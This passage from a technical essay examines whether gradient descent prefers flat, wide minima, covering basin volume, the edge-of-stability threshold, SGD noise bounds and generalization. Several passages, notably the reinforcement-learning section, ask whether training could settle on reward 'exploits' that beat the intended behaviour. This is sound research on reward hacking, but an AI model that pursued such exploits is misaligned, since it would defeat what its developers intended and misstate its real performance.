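So far, the trained networks have mostly been better than random ones. Fan and colleagues looked for good solutions that training misses. They trained some networks on a full image dataset and others on small fractions of it, then measured every network's basin using only a small fraction. A network that has learned from 60,000 digits also fits any 60 of them, so it is also a valid minimum for the small dataset.

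When loss was measured on the small dataset, networks trained on all the data had far smaller basins than networks trained on only the small dataset. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, random moves away from the small-data networks went farther before the loss crossed the threshold than any random move away from the full-data networks. But a simple network trained on all of MNIST classified 97.7% of new images correctly, compared with 67.5% for one trained on 0.1% of the data. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 52.8% and 19.7%. Training on the small datasets never produced networks like those trained on all the data.

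Adding images to the training set soon pushes the loss of a network trained on fewer images above the threshold, and its basin vanishes. The basins of the better networks usually shrink too, but they remain, and some that were relatively small become the largest. At every dataset size that Fan and colleagues tried for the two image collections, the network trained on that much data had a larger basin than the networks trained on bigger datasets. The results also held for other architectures, plain SGD and different loss thresholds.

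Fan and colleagues infer from their tests with mislabelled images that most small basins are bad, and they say the few good ones are very hard to find. Peleg and Hein found a similar example at a smaller scale. Their narrowest network generalized much better after training on 400 images than on a few dozen, so good weights existed that SGD did not find with less data.

These findings agree with the looser claim that training tends to find large basins, but they don't prove that volume is the cause. Sixty digits contain little information about the features that a network learns from 60,000 digits, so the loss on those 60 does little to move gradient descent towards the better network, whatever its volume. Fan and colleagues describe the bias towards larger volume as modest. They also cite Peleg and Hein as confirming that guessed networks generalize like trained ones, but Peleg and Hein report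 the opposite.

Two tasks were exceptions to this pattern, classifying points arranged in a "swiss roll" and modular arithmetic, in which a network learns calculations with remainders after division by 97. When the training set was large enough, the trained networks sometimes had smaller basins than networks trained on still larger datasets. Basin size varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes, so the ranking is uncertain. Fan and colleagues also extended training on modular arithmetic from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. Training loss hardly changed, but accuracy on new problems rose dramatically while the basin shrank steadily.

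The exceptions don't necessarily refute the volume hypothesis, because minima with smaller individual basins may still have more total volume. If one kind of solution has a single basin of volume 10⁻⁴⁰ and another has 10⁵⁰ separate basins of volume 10⁻⁸⁰, the second kind has 10 billion times the total volume. This could also reconcile the shrinking basins with the finding that generalizing networks have more volume during grokking, since that finding concerns total volume and Fan and colleagues measured single basins. But the explanation is hard to test without an estimate of how many minima of each kind exist.

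### Why a small volume does not make a solution unreachable

Guess and Check needs a number of draws inversely proportional to the volume of its target, but gradient descent can reach a small target without that many attempts, as Scherlis and Belrose's figure for Pythia 31M illustrates.

Gradient descent can be far more likely than random guessing to reach a basin, as a simple bowl-shaped loss shows. Suppose the loss is ½r² in 1,000 dimensions, where r is the distance from the minimum, and networks start at random points in the ball of radius 1 around the minimum. If the basin has a radius of 0.1, a random guess in the ball lands in it with a probability of 1 in 10^1000. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies the distance by 0.9 at every step, so it enters the basin within 22 steps from any starting point in the ball. The basin of attraction therefore includes the entire ball.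 Adding dimensions would reduce the 0.1-radius basin's share of the ball's volume without increasing the number of steps needed.

The pit in the earlier one-weight example had a tiny basin but, with very small steps, a very large basin of attraction. The same can happen when two minima are equally low. Suppose one weight w ranges from 0 to 10, and the loss is 0 from w = 0 to w = 2, rises linearly to 1 at w = 3, and falls linearly back to 0 at w = 10. With a threshold of 0.01, the flat stretch has a basin 2.01 wide, while the basin of the minimum at w = 10 is only 0.07 wide. Guess and Check would end in the flat stretch about 97% of the time. Gradient descent with very small steps would end there from only 30% of starting points, because the loss slopes down towards the small basin everywhere beyond w = 3.

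Fan and colleagues' measurements show that in real networks, too, a larger basin doesn't always make a solution easier for training to reach. A network trained on all of MNIST has a smaller basin on the full dataset than on 60 images, since adding data shrinks basins. Yet training on the full dataset finds networks of this kind, while training on the 60 images misses them. The full dataset removes the competing solutions and creates slopes that lead to the better ones.

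An exploit that scores no better than the intended behaviour might lose out as the full-data networks did on 60 images. Peleg and Hein's restarted networks are a closer comparison for extreme solutions, which score higher than their rivals. SGD moved those networks from solutions that are common among random draws to ones that are rare, because the loss was lower there and sloped downwards from where the networks started.

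## How the step size excludes sharp minima

High curvature can keep gradient descent out of a minimum, though a small basin alone doesn't. Each step is the slope times the step size η, so a step can overshoot the bottom of a very sharp minimum and land farther from it than it started.

### The stability threshold

Suppose a loss with one weight has its minimum at w = 0 and a constant curvature a, so that L(w) = ½aw². The slope is aw, and a step of gradient descent gives

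w ← w − η · aw = (1 − ηa) · w

Each step therefore multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. With η = 0.1 and a start at w = 1, three curvatures give the following results:

| Curvature | Factor per step | First three steps | Distance after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | 0.000001 |
| 19 | −0.9 | −0.9, 0.81, −0.729 | 0.12 |
| 21 | −1.1 | −1.1, 1.21, −1.331 | 6.7 |

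At a curvature of 5, the weight approaches the minimum from one side. At 19, it overshoots at every step but lands a little closer each time, and at 21 it overshoots and lands a little farther away. The distance shrinks only if the factor lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature must be below the stability threshold of 2/η, which is 20 here.

The pit in the earlier one-weight example has a curvature of 20,000, so its factor is −1,999 at the same step size. A network that lands 0.001 from the bottom is about 2 away from it after one step. Gradient descent would need a step size below 0.0001 to settle in the pit.

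With many weights, the same calculation applies separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, with the eigenvalue as the curvature. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with curvatures of 20 and 1. A step size of 0.09 converges in both directions, while 0.11 converges in the flatter one and diverges in the sharper one. Convergence therefore depends on the sharpness, which is the largest curvature, and one direction that is too sharp can drive a network away from a minimum even if a billion others are flat.

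The threshold therefore doesn't rank minima by volume. For example, in 1,000 dimensions, one quadratic minimum could have a curvature of 19 in every direction, while a second has a curvature of 21 in one direction and 1 in all the others. By the determinant formula, the second has a basin about 639 orders of magnitude larger. Yet with η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle at the first but not the second.

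A network that can't settle at a minimum may still stay close to it, because many losses become less curved away from the bottom. For example, suppose the loss is a V-shaped valley with a slope of 1 on each side and a tip rounded off over a tiny distance. The sharpness at the tip is very large, but a step from either side with η = 0.1 moves the weight by only 0.1. The weight eventually jumps back and forth across the tip, and the loss stays within 0.1 of its minimum.

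Most training uses variants of gradient descent that have other thresholds. Polyak momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, and Nesterov momentum does the same but computes the gradient a little farther ahead. Adam averages recent gradients, giving the newest a weight of 1 − β₁, and divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Engineers often set β and β₁ to 0.9, which gives these limits:

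| Method | General threshold | With β or β₁ = 0.9 | At η = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 2/η | 2/η | 2,000 |
| Polyak momentum | (2 + 2β)/η | 3.8/η | 3,800 |
| Nesterov momentum | (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η) | 1.36/η | 1,357 |
| Adam | 2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η) | 38/η | 38,000 |

Adam's limit applies to the preconditioned sharpness, which is the largest curvature after rescaling each weight by the typical size of its gradients. For example, a curvature of 10,000 along a weight whose gradients are typically around 10 counts as 1,000. According to *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), the ordinary sharpness can therefore keep rising during training with Adam.

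### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

The threshold matters because training tends to move into sharper regions. Cohen and colleagues found this tendency with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from all the training examples at every step and so has no random noise. In one experiment, a small network learned 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a step size of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold. The sharpness rose throughout training, apart from a brief dip at the start. In a larger image classifier, trained with practically infinitesimal steps, it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6.

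They called this progressive sharpening. It was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, the sharpness fell at the end of training as the networks became more confident. Nobody has fully explained why the sharpness rises. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that it rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilize and the effective step size leaves room for it to increase.

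Progressive sharpening is some evidence against premise 2, the preference for wide regions. In these experiments, following the slope of the loss led to sharper regions, and a large step size stopped the sharpness from rising further.

At ordinary step sizes the sharpness soon reaches the threshold. In a run with η = 0.01, it climbed to the threshold of 200, and the weights began to oscillate increasingly widely along the sharpest direction. After about 215 steps the loss spiked. On a quadratic loss the weights would have diverged, but here training recovered. The loss kept falling over the long run, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above the threshold. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

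To test whether the step size was holding the sharpness down, one experiment trained a network with a step size of 2/200 until it reached the edge of stability, then cut the step size to 2/300 after 6,000 steps. The sharpness started to rise immediately and stopped rising only at the new threshold of 300. Smaller steps can avoid the edge, but they slow training down. One network needed 3,700 steps with a step size small enough to avoid the edge and 1,000 with a larger one.

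*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) extended the finding to Adam and similar methods. The same network was trained on CIFAR-10 without noise using eight of these methods, and the preconditioned sharpness levelled off at 38/η each time.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why training recovers instead of diverging. A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant. The next term of the approximation, the cubic one, describes how the curvature changes from place to place. A loss with two weights is enough to show its effect:

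L(x, s) = ½sx² − 0.02s

For any fixed s, the loss along x is a valley with its floor at x = 0 and a curvature of s. The floor slopes gently down towards larger s, where the valley is narrower. The product sx² is the cubic term. Gradient descent updates the two weights as follows:

x ← (1 − ηs) · x

s ← s + η · (0.02 − ½x²)

With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and training goes through a cycle:

1. While x is close to 0, s rises by 0.002 per step. This is progressive sharpening.
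2. When s passes 20, the weight x starts to oscillate across the valley in growing swings. At s = 20.5, each step multiplies x by −1.05.
3. Once x is more than 0.2 from the floor, ½x² exceeds 0.02 and s begins to fall. At x = 0.6 it falls by 0.016 per step.
4. When s is back below 20, the oscillation dies down. At s = 19.5, each step multiplies x by −0.95. Eventually s starts to rise again.

The oscillation lowers the sharpness because the gradients on the valley's walls push the network toward wider parts of the valley, where bouncing between the walls gives a lower average loss. Damian and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to the path of a method that minimizes the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. They assume that progressive sharpening continues along this path and that only one eigenvalue reaches the threshold.

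### The central flow and its successors

It is common for several eigenvalues to reach the threshold together, and their oscillations then interact in complex and often chaotic ways. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid this difficulty by describing only the average path of the weights. With one eigenvalue at the threshold, their central flow is

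dw/dt = −η · [∇L(w) + ½σ² · ∇S(w)]

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness, and σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. Below the threshold σ² is zero, and the equation describes gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are tiny. At the threshold, σ² takes exactly the value that stops the sharpness from rising further.

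In the two-weight example, σ² is 0.04, an oscillation of about 0.2. The flow stops at s = 20 because raising s is the only way to lower the loss. In a network with many weights, the flow can continue in any direction that leaves the sharpness unchanged. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. It accurately predicted the long-run paths of several practical networks under full-batch training. However, its derivation relies on the observation that the sharpness stays at the threshold and doesn't explain why it does.

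In 2026, three papers addressed this gap and the informal steps in the derivation. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models the oscillation's centre, direction and size with three linked equations. The equations place no limit on the sharpness, but the feedback between them holds it near 2/η, much as in the two-weight example. The model also reproduces the first overshoot past the threshold, which the central flow smooths away. Simulating it takes about three times as much computation as ordinary gradient descent.

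Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, looks for conditions under which gradient descent approaches the central flow. The loss has a steep valley and a much weaker slope along its floor, whose relative strength is ε. The oscillation reverses at every step, the self-stabilization cycle takes on the order of 1/√ε steps, and movement along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. The central flow is the limit as ε goes to zero. Berthier presents this as a formal derivation, not a proof, and has to assume that the limiting path stays within the threshold. In some artificial examples it doesn't, and the prediction fails.

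*Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) derives the central flow and an earlier alternative, rod flow, from the same function of two consecutive weight settings. Rod flow averages out only the individual oscillations, while the central flow also averages out the self-stabilization cycle. The paper also derives central flows for momentum and Adam, which closely followed the training of small networks. This extends the picture of a confined descent to methods much closer to those used to train language models, although it still leaves out the noise of small batches.

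### Sharpness in language model training

Finding the largest eigenvalue for a large language model takes a great deal of computation. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, instead look for the smallest step size at which the next update would raise the loss, which usually takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. They divide 2 by this step size to get what they call the critical sharpness.

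In saved versions of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, the critical sharpness fell quickly at first. It then rose through the rest of pre-training on 4 trillion tokens and a further stage on 50 billion, while the step size kept falling. We would expect this rise from the threshold, but critical sharpness is measured only along the direction of the update, so it can miss a much sharper direction.

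Kalra and colleagues also trained smaller models for which they could measure the preconditioned sharpness directly. The sharpness fell while the step size increased during warmup, stayed at the threshold while the step size was constant, and rose when the step size decayed.

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found the same pattern with a different measure. They added random noise to the weights of five language models and recorded how much the predictions changed. For Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, whose step size was constant for much of training, the estimated sharpness stayed level and then jumped when the step size started to fall. SmolLM3 checkpoints from that point on also lost more of their general abilities when fine-tuned. The timing suggests that the decay caused the sharpening, but the researchers do not claim this. Their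 measure also mostly reflects the average curvature rather than the largest, and they checked it against true sharpness on only one model, which had 14 million weights.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, tested the threshold on more than 3,000 saved models, each with 43 to 787 million weights, from over 100 training runs. Noise from small batches lowers the threshold, so they couldn't simply compare the sharpness with 38/η. They replaced the loss around each saved model with its quadratic approximation, corrected for negative curvature, and simulated further training with a range of step sizes. They used the smallest step size at which the simulation diverged as their estimate of the critical step size.

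For many of the saved models, the critical step size was close to the one in use, so training was at the edge of stability. This pattern largely disappeared with small batches. It also disappeared after a large cut in the step size, when the sharpness stayed well below the stability threshold for the rest of the run. After a moderate cut, the sharpness could climb back to the threshold. A smaller step size therefore allows training to settle in sharper minima but doesn't guarantee that it will reach them.

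Two other results from Cai and colleagues complicate the idea that the threshold determines where training can go. With a peak step size of 0.04, the critical step size averaged about a tenth of the actual step size. Training continued but ended with a higher loss, so networks can spend time in regions far too sharp for them to settle in. The loss also curved slightly downwards in some directions throughout training, so these models were not at true minima.

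Muon, a newer optimizer for language models than Adam, evens out the strength of the update across the directions of each weight matrix. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, studied a version without momentum on models with 22 million to 1 billion weights. A measure of sharpness adapted to Muon still levelled off near 2/η. However, the point where a step stops lowering the loss differed from the point where successive steps reverse. These two points coincide for gradient descent on a one-weight quadratic. Since each optimizer has its own measure of sharpness, a minimum that is too sharp for one may be stable for another.

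### Which optima the threshold keeps out

The threshold supports premise 2 more strongly than volume does, because it applies to any smooth minimum, no matter how low its loss is.

In a demonstration from the tutorial *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* (Wu, Wang and Fazel, 2025), a network with 1,000 hidden units learned to fit a curve to 30 noisy points. With a step size of 0.5, it learned a curve made of few straight pieces, and with smaller step sizes the curves had more pieces. A curve with few pieces generally can't pass through 30 noisy points, so the larger step size probably kept the network from reaching solutions with a lower training loss.

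How much the threshold excludes depends on the step size the engineer picks. Halving the step size doubles the threshold, and many schedules cut the step size to a tenth, which raises the threshold tenfold. Some reduce it to zero, as in the last stage of OLMo-2's training, and the threshold then grows without limit. But the parameters move little by then, so training could reach a sharp optimum only if one were close by.

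The threshold also doesn't lead training to the flattest minimum. In the central flow, nothing opposes sharpness until it reaches 2/η, and the opposing force is then only strong enough to hold it there. In the two-weight example, s stays at 20 although the valley is wider at every smaller value of s.

A minimum can have any objective value and still be stable if it is wide enough to keep its curvature below the threshold. A bowl-shaped pit of depth D and half-width r has curvature 2D/r². With η = 0.1, a stable pit can be up to 10 deep if its half-width is 1, and up to 1,000 deep if its half-width is 10. At a fixed width, though, a more extreme score makes the pit sharper, which gives the four-step argument some support for plain gradient descent.

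That support depends on the shape of the pit and the training method. A pit with a flat floor and steep walls has low sharpness at the bottom, however deep or narrow it is. With Adam, multiplying the whole objective by 1,000 leaves the preconditioned sharpness almost unchanged, because the gradients Adam divides by grow by the same factor.

The limit on sharpness also applies to a particular setting of the weights rather than to the behaviour it produces, because two settings can compute the same function but differ in sharpness. An exploit that is too sharp to be stable at one setting may therefore be stable at another.

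## What gradient noise adds to the preference for flat minima

The threshold of 2/η comes from full-batch training. With SGD, each batch contains different examples, so the curvature changes from step to step. A minimum can therefore be stable under full-batch gradient descent but unstable under SGD.

Wu, Ma and E (2018), in *How SGD Selects the Global Minima in Over-parameterized Learning*, show this with one weight w and two training examples, whose losses are

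L₁(w) = min{w², 0.1(w − 1)²}

L₂(w) = min{w², 1.9(w − 1)²}

The average loss has minima at w = 0 and w = 1, where both examples have zero loss and the average curvature is 2. With η = 0.7, full-batch gradient descent multiplies the displacement from a nearby minimum by −0.4 at every step, so it can settle at either.

At w = 0 each example has a curvature of 2, so visiting the examples one at a time changes nothing. At w = 1 the first example has a curvature of 0.2 and the second 3.8. A step on the first multiplies the displacement from w = 1 by 0.86, and a step on the second multiplies it by −1.66, so one step on each increases the distance from w = 1 by 43%. A run that started 0.00001 away from w = 1 ended at w = 0.

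### Linear stability and non-uniformity

To extend this to other losses, Wu, Ma and E replace each example's loss near a minimum with its quadratic approximation. They call a minimum linearly stable for SGD if the squared distance from it, averaged over the random choice of batches, never exceeds a fixed multiple of its starting value. With one weight and one example per step, each step multiplies this average by

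(1 − ηa)² + η²s²

where a is the mean curvature and s is the standard deviation of the curvatures across examples. They call s the non-uniformity. The first term is the same as for plain gradient descent, and the noise adds the second. The minimum is stable if the sum is at most 1. At w = 1 in the example, s is 1.8 and the sum is 1.75.

With many weights, s² is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix obtained by subtracting the square of the average Hessian from the average of the examples' squared Hessians. The corresponding condition requires a sharpness of at most 2/η, as before, and a non-uniformity of at most about √B/η, for a batch size B much smaller than the dataset.

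The team tested the second limit on a network that had learned 1,000 clothing images by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.1. The minimum had a sharpness of 19.7, just under the threshold of 20, and a non-uniformity of 45.2. The limit on non-uniformity is 10 for batches of one image and 20 for batches of four, and SGD left the minimum in both cases. They repeated the test after adding 200 images with random labels, which raised the non-uniformity to 51.7. SGD with batches of 100, for which the limit is about 100, stayed at the minimum.

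This limit doesn't concern flatness directly, but in the networks that Wu, Ma and E trained, sharpness and non-uniformity were roughly proportional, so smaller batches also led to flatter minima. Their theory doesn't explain this correlation.

### Bounds on all the curvatures together

Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, explain why noise acts against sharpness. With squared error, an example's gradient is its error times the gradient of the network's output. The noise is therefore larger where the loss is larger, and it is strongest in the directions where the weights affect the output most, which are the sharp ones. If μ₀ is a lower limit on the strength of this alignment (which was around 1 in a convolutional network they tested), a linearly stable minimum must satisfy

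‖H‖_F ≤ (1/η) · √(B/μ₀)

The left side is the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues. The paper's abstract puts the step size inside the square root, but the theorem and its proof put it outside. When a minimum exceeds the limit, the expected loss grows exponentially. In the paper's small experiments, SGD moved from a sharp minimum to a region of high loss within ten steps.

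*The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) proves that, for batches of one example, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) can be at most 2/η. Plain gradient descent limits only the largest eigenvalue to 2/η. The difference is large when there are many directions. If a minimum has a curvature of 1 in each of 1,000 directions and η is 0.1, every curvature is far below the threshold of 20, so gradient descent can settle there. But the trace is 1,000, which is 50 times the limit for SGD.

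The trace bound also connects stability with volume. If the curvatures in 1,000 directions add up to at most 20, their product is largest when each is 0.02, which gives the smallest basin under the quadratic formula for volume. That basin is about 1,500 orders of magnitude larger than the smallest one in which plain gradient descent is stable. Gradient noise therefore supports premise 2, the preference for wide regions, more strongly than the deterministic threshold does.

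All these bounds assume that the minimum fits every training example exactly. Every example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so the noise fades as the network approaches it and SGD can converge. The assumption fails for two examples with losses ½(w − 1)² and ½(w + 1)². Their average loss is lowest at w = 0, but each step there pulls the weight towards 1 or −1. The non-uniformity is zero, yet SGD with η = 0.1 keeps wandering by about 0.23 on either side of the minimum.

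The bounds also rely on squared error and quadratic approximations. Wu, Ma and E exclude cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, because its Hessian vanishes at the minima.

### Noise as temperature

Another account treats the noise as heat. A particle in a valley jiggles at random and sometimes gets over the barrier into the next valley, more often when the temperature is high. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics*, apply this idea to SGD, with η/B in the role of temperature and noise proportional to the Hessian. The average time to escape is proportional to

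exp[(2B·ΔL/η) · (q/a + (1 − q)/b)]

where ΔL is the height of the barrier, a is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route, b is the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route.

If B = 10, η = 0.1, ΔL = 0.05, q = ½ and b = 1, the exponent is 10 for a minimum with curvature 1 and 5.5 for one with curvature 10, so SGD stays about 90 times as long in the flatter minimum. If the noise were equally strong in all directions and at all points, the ratio would be only about 3. Raising the batch size to 100 has an even larger effect, increasing the exponent for the flatter minimum from 10 to 100 and making escape practically impossible.

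The formula also helps show whether width matters more than score. In a bowl-shaped pit of half-width r, ΔL/a equals r²/2 at any depth, because a deeper pit of the same width is also more curved and therefore noisier. A better score therefore increases the escape time only through the term for the top of the barrier. With uniform noise, by contrast, the escape time grows exponentially with depth.

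Xie and colleagues assume that the loss is close to quadratic around the minimum and the top of the barrier, that the noise is weak, and that the network stays in a valley long enough to reach a near-equilibrium. They also model SGD as a continuous process, which is accurate only for small steps. *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks* (Ma and Ying, 2021) points out that escape times grow exponentially with barrier height in diffusion theories but only logarithmically in stability theory, which better fits the fast escapes observed. Wu, Wang and Su attribute these fast escapes to feedback, since the noise gets stronger as the network moves uphill.

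Xie and colleagues intend their theory for slower escapes, and it fitted escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps. Their theory therefore applies mostly to minima that SGD leaves eventually, and the other account to minima that SGD leaves almost immediately. But if a stable minimum fits every example exactly, the noise shrinks toward zero near it and SGD may never leave.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied when during training SGD settles into a particular valley. They trained a network on MNIST with SGD, copied it at various points, and continued training each copy with noiseless gradient descent, which moves into the nearest valley. Copies made early in training ended in sharper valleys with higher test loss than copies made later. After a certain point, all the copies ended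 at solutions that misclassified nearly the same images. In most settings, SGD reached that point no later than its first perfect score on the training images.

Stronger noise delayed the freezing and led to flatter final networks. In the team's two-valley model, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flatter valley if the landscape stays fixed. But it also keeps the network moving between valleys until later in training, when the landscape favours the flatter one more strongly, and this second effect is larger. The preference appears even when both valleys are stable, so it doesn't depend on the stability bounds. Because the model gives both valleys the same depth, it doesn't test whether training would favour a flat valley over a deeper, sharper one.

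### Noise that leads to sharper minima and to maxima

The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) concludes that SGD tends to end at flatter solutions than full-batch gradient descent with the same step size, but that some kinds of noise can reverse this. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) constructs extreme cases. In the simplest, the loss is ½xw², where x is 1 or −2 with equal probability at each step. The average loss is −¼w², so w = 0 is a maximum and full-batch gradient descent moves away from it.

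With η = 1, SGD sets w to 0 whenever x is 1 and triples it whenever x is −2. Once w is 0 it stays there, and the chance of avoiding this for ten steps is 1 in 1,024. SGD therefore ends at the maximum almost surely. The average distance from the maximum still grows by half at every step, because the few runs that have not yet reached 0 triple their distance each time.

Linear stability is also defined by an average, so it can mislead in the same way at a minimum. Suppose two examples have curvatures of 9 and 33 and η is 0.1. The mean curvature of 21 is above the threshold, so gradient descent multiplies the distance to the minimum by −1.1 at each step and diverges. SGD multiplies the distance by 0.1 or −2.3, depending on which example it samples. One step on each example shrinks the distance to 23% of its earlier value, so a typical run converges on a quadratic loss. In a real network, an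 unlucky series of steps could throw the weights out of the basin before they converge. Still, noise can let SGD settle at a minimum that is too sharp for gradient descent.

Ziyin and colleagues also describe a loss with two weights and four minima, in which the noise vanishes at the two sharper minima and persists at the two flatter ones. For some noise strengths, if SGD converges at all, it converges to one of the sharper minima, which also have the lower loss in this example. In a toy network with one hidden unit and conflicting labels, all 1,000 runs with η = 0.1 ended at a saddle point (a flat spot that is neither a minimum nor a maximum), although runs with η = 0.001 found the best solutions. The researchers call these constructions simplistic and far from practice, but the examples show that noise alone doesn't guarantee flatness.

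### When label noise decides the outcome

Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) exactly solve a less contrived model in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* The model is a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by several matrices in turn. The labels come from a fixed linear rule plus random noise, and "label noise" here includes anything in the data that the network can't fit. Scaling one matrix up and another down to compensate gives many equally good settings, which range from flat to arbitrarily sharp as measured by the trace.

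For small step sizes, SGD behaves as if it were minimizing

L + (η/4) · (average squared length of the batch gradient)

Among parameter settings with the same lowest loss, stochastic gradient descent is biased toward those where the mini-batch gradients are smallest. Full-batch gradient descent lacks this bias because the full gradient is zero at every minimum.

The sharpness at the end of training splits into two parts:

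T = T_min + Δ_SGD

T_min is the lowest sharpness at which a network of this design can fit the data, so any method that reaches the lowest loss ends with at least that much sharpness. Δ_SGD is the extra sharpness caused by SGD's bias toward solutions where the batch gradients are small. It is zero only if the label noise is equally strong across the outputs and uncorrelated between them.

For example, suppose a two-layer network has to copy two independent inputs to two outputs. T_min is 8, and the final sharpness depends on the ratio between the noise levels of the two outputs:

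| Noise ratio | T_min | Δ_SGD | Final sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 to 1 | 8 | 10.7 | 18.7 |
| 100 to 1 | 8 | 137.7 | 145.7 |

The trace is the sum of the two outputs' sensitivities to the weights, each measured as a squared gradient. Both sensitivities are 4 at the flattest solution. When one output is ten times noisier than the other, SGD lowers the noisier output's sensitivity to about 3 and lets the other's rise to about 15.8. This makes the batch gradients about 23% smaller in mean square but more than doubles the sharpness.

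Xu and colleagues found the same tendency in nonlinear networks, including transformers, which most language models use. More uneven label noise produced sharper solutions, until the sharpness leveled off. In a linear network, the sharpening stopped when they switched to full-batch gradient descent. They suggest that language data could have a similar effect, since words like "the" are much easier to predict than nouns. Their theory covers only small step sizes, and they say that large ones might suppress the sharpening.

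For premise 2, this means the preference for flatness depends on the data. If the network can fit every example exactly, the batch gradients vanish at all the best solutions. The preference in the model then disappears, and only the stability bounds remain.

### Reinforcement learning

The trace and Frobenius bounds, as stated, don't apply to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Wu, Ma and E define linear stability around a point where every possible update is zero, and they note that such points don't always exist. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for actions it samples itself, and it has no correct answers to fit exactly. Suppose a policy outputs w plus Gaussian noise with variance 1, and the reward is minus the square of the output. The best w is 0. But the basic policy-gradient method makes each sampled action more or less likely according to its reward,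 so at w = 0 an output of 1 moves w by −η and an output of −1 moves it by +η. These updates cancel only on average.

Persistent noise could still push a policy out of an optimum narrower than the range over which noise usually moves its parameters. But that range depends on the rewards and on how randomly the policy acts, so 2/η no longer gives the limit on sharpness. Xu and colleagues' model allows for conflicting samples, but its data are fixed, whereas a policy's samples change as it learns.

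Noise might even favour an exploit. Many methods subtract the average reward from each sample's reward before computing the update, so a policy that earns the same reward every time gets no updates. An exploit that reliably earned the maximum reward would therefore produce no gradient noise, while intended behaviour that sometimes failed would still produce some. SGD could then settle at the exploit even if it were sharper than the intended behaviour, as SGD settles at the sharper minima in Ziyin and colleagues' example.

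## Flatness, generalization and the reparameterization critique

Much of the interest in flat minima comes from the idea that they generalize better than sharp ones. If so, sharpness would reflect what a network has learned, and a limit on sharpness would limit what training can produce. The main objection is that a network can compute the same function at a flat setting of its weights and at a sharp one.

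### Why flat minima might generalize

In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that flat minima should generalize better because a network at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits, and a short description that fits the data is less likely to fit by luck. If the loss may rise by at most ε, a weight with curvature λ must be specified to within about √(2ε/λ). Raising the curvature from 1 to 100 makes this tolerance ten times tighter, so each weight needs about 3.3 more bits. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), they also argued that flatness alone isn't enough and that a minimum should be equally flat for each weight.

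A simpler intuition is to treat the loss on new data as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. The same shift then raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

*Flatness and Generalization* (2026) sorts most of the mathematical guarantees into two groups. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a network with random noise added to its weights. In one common form, for losses between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

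test loss ≤ training loss + √[(KL + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n]

Both losses are averages over the noise. KL is the divergence of the noisy weights' distribution from a prior, which the analyst must fix before seeing the data. If the prior is a Gaussian around zero and both distributions have standard deviation σ in every direction, KL is ‖w‖²/2σ², where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A flat minimum tolerates a larger σ before the training loss rises, and a larger σ makes KL smaller. With ‖w‖ = 10, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the last term from about 0.22 to 0.11. The size of the weights matters as much as the flatness, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a flat minimum with large weights will generalize.

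The other group starts from stability. If SGD with a large step size can settle only at sufficiently flat minima, any guarantee that holds for all such minima also holds for the one SGD reaches.

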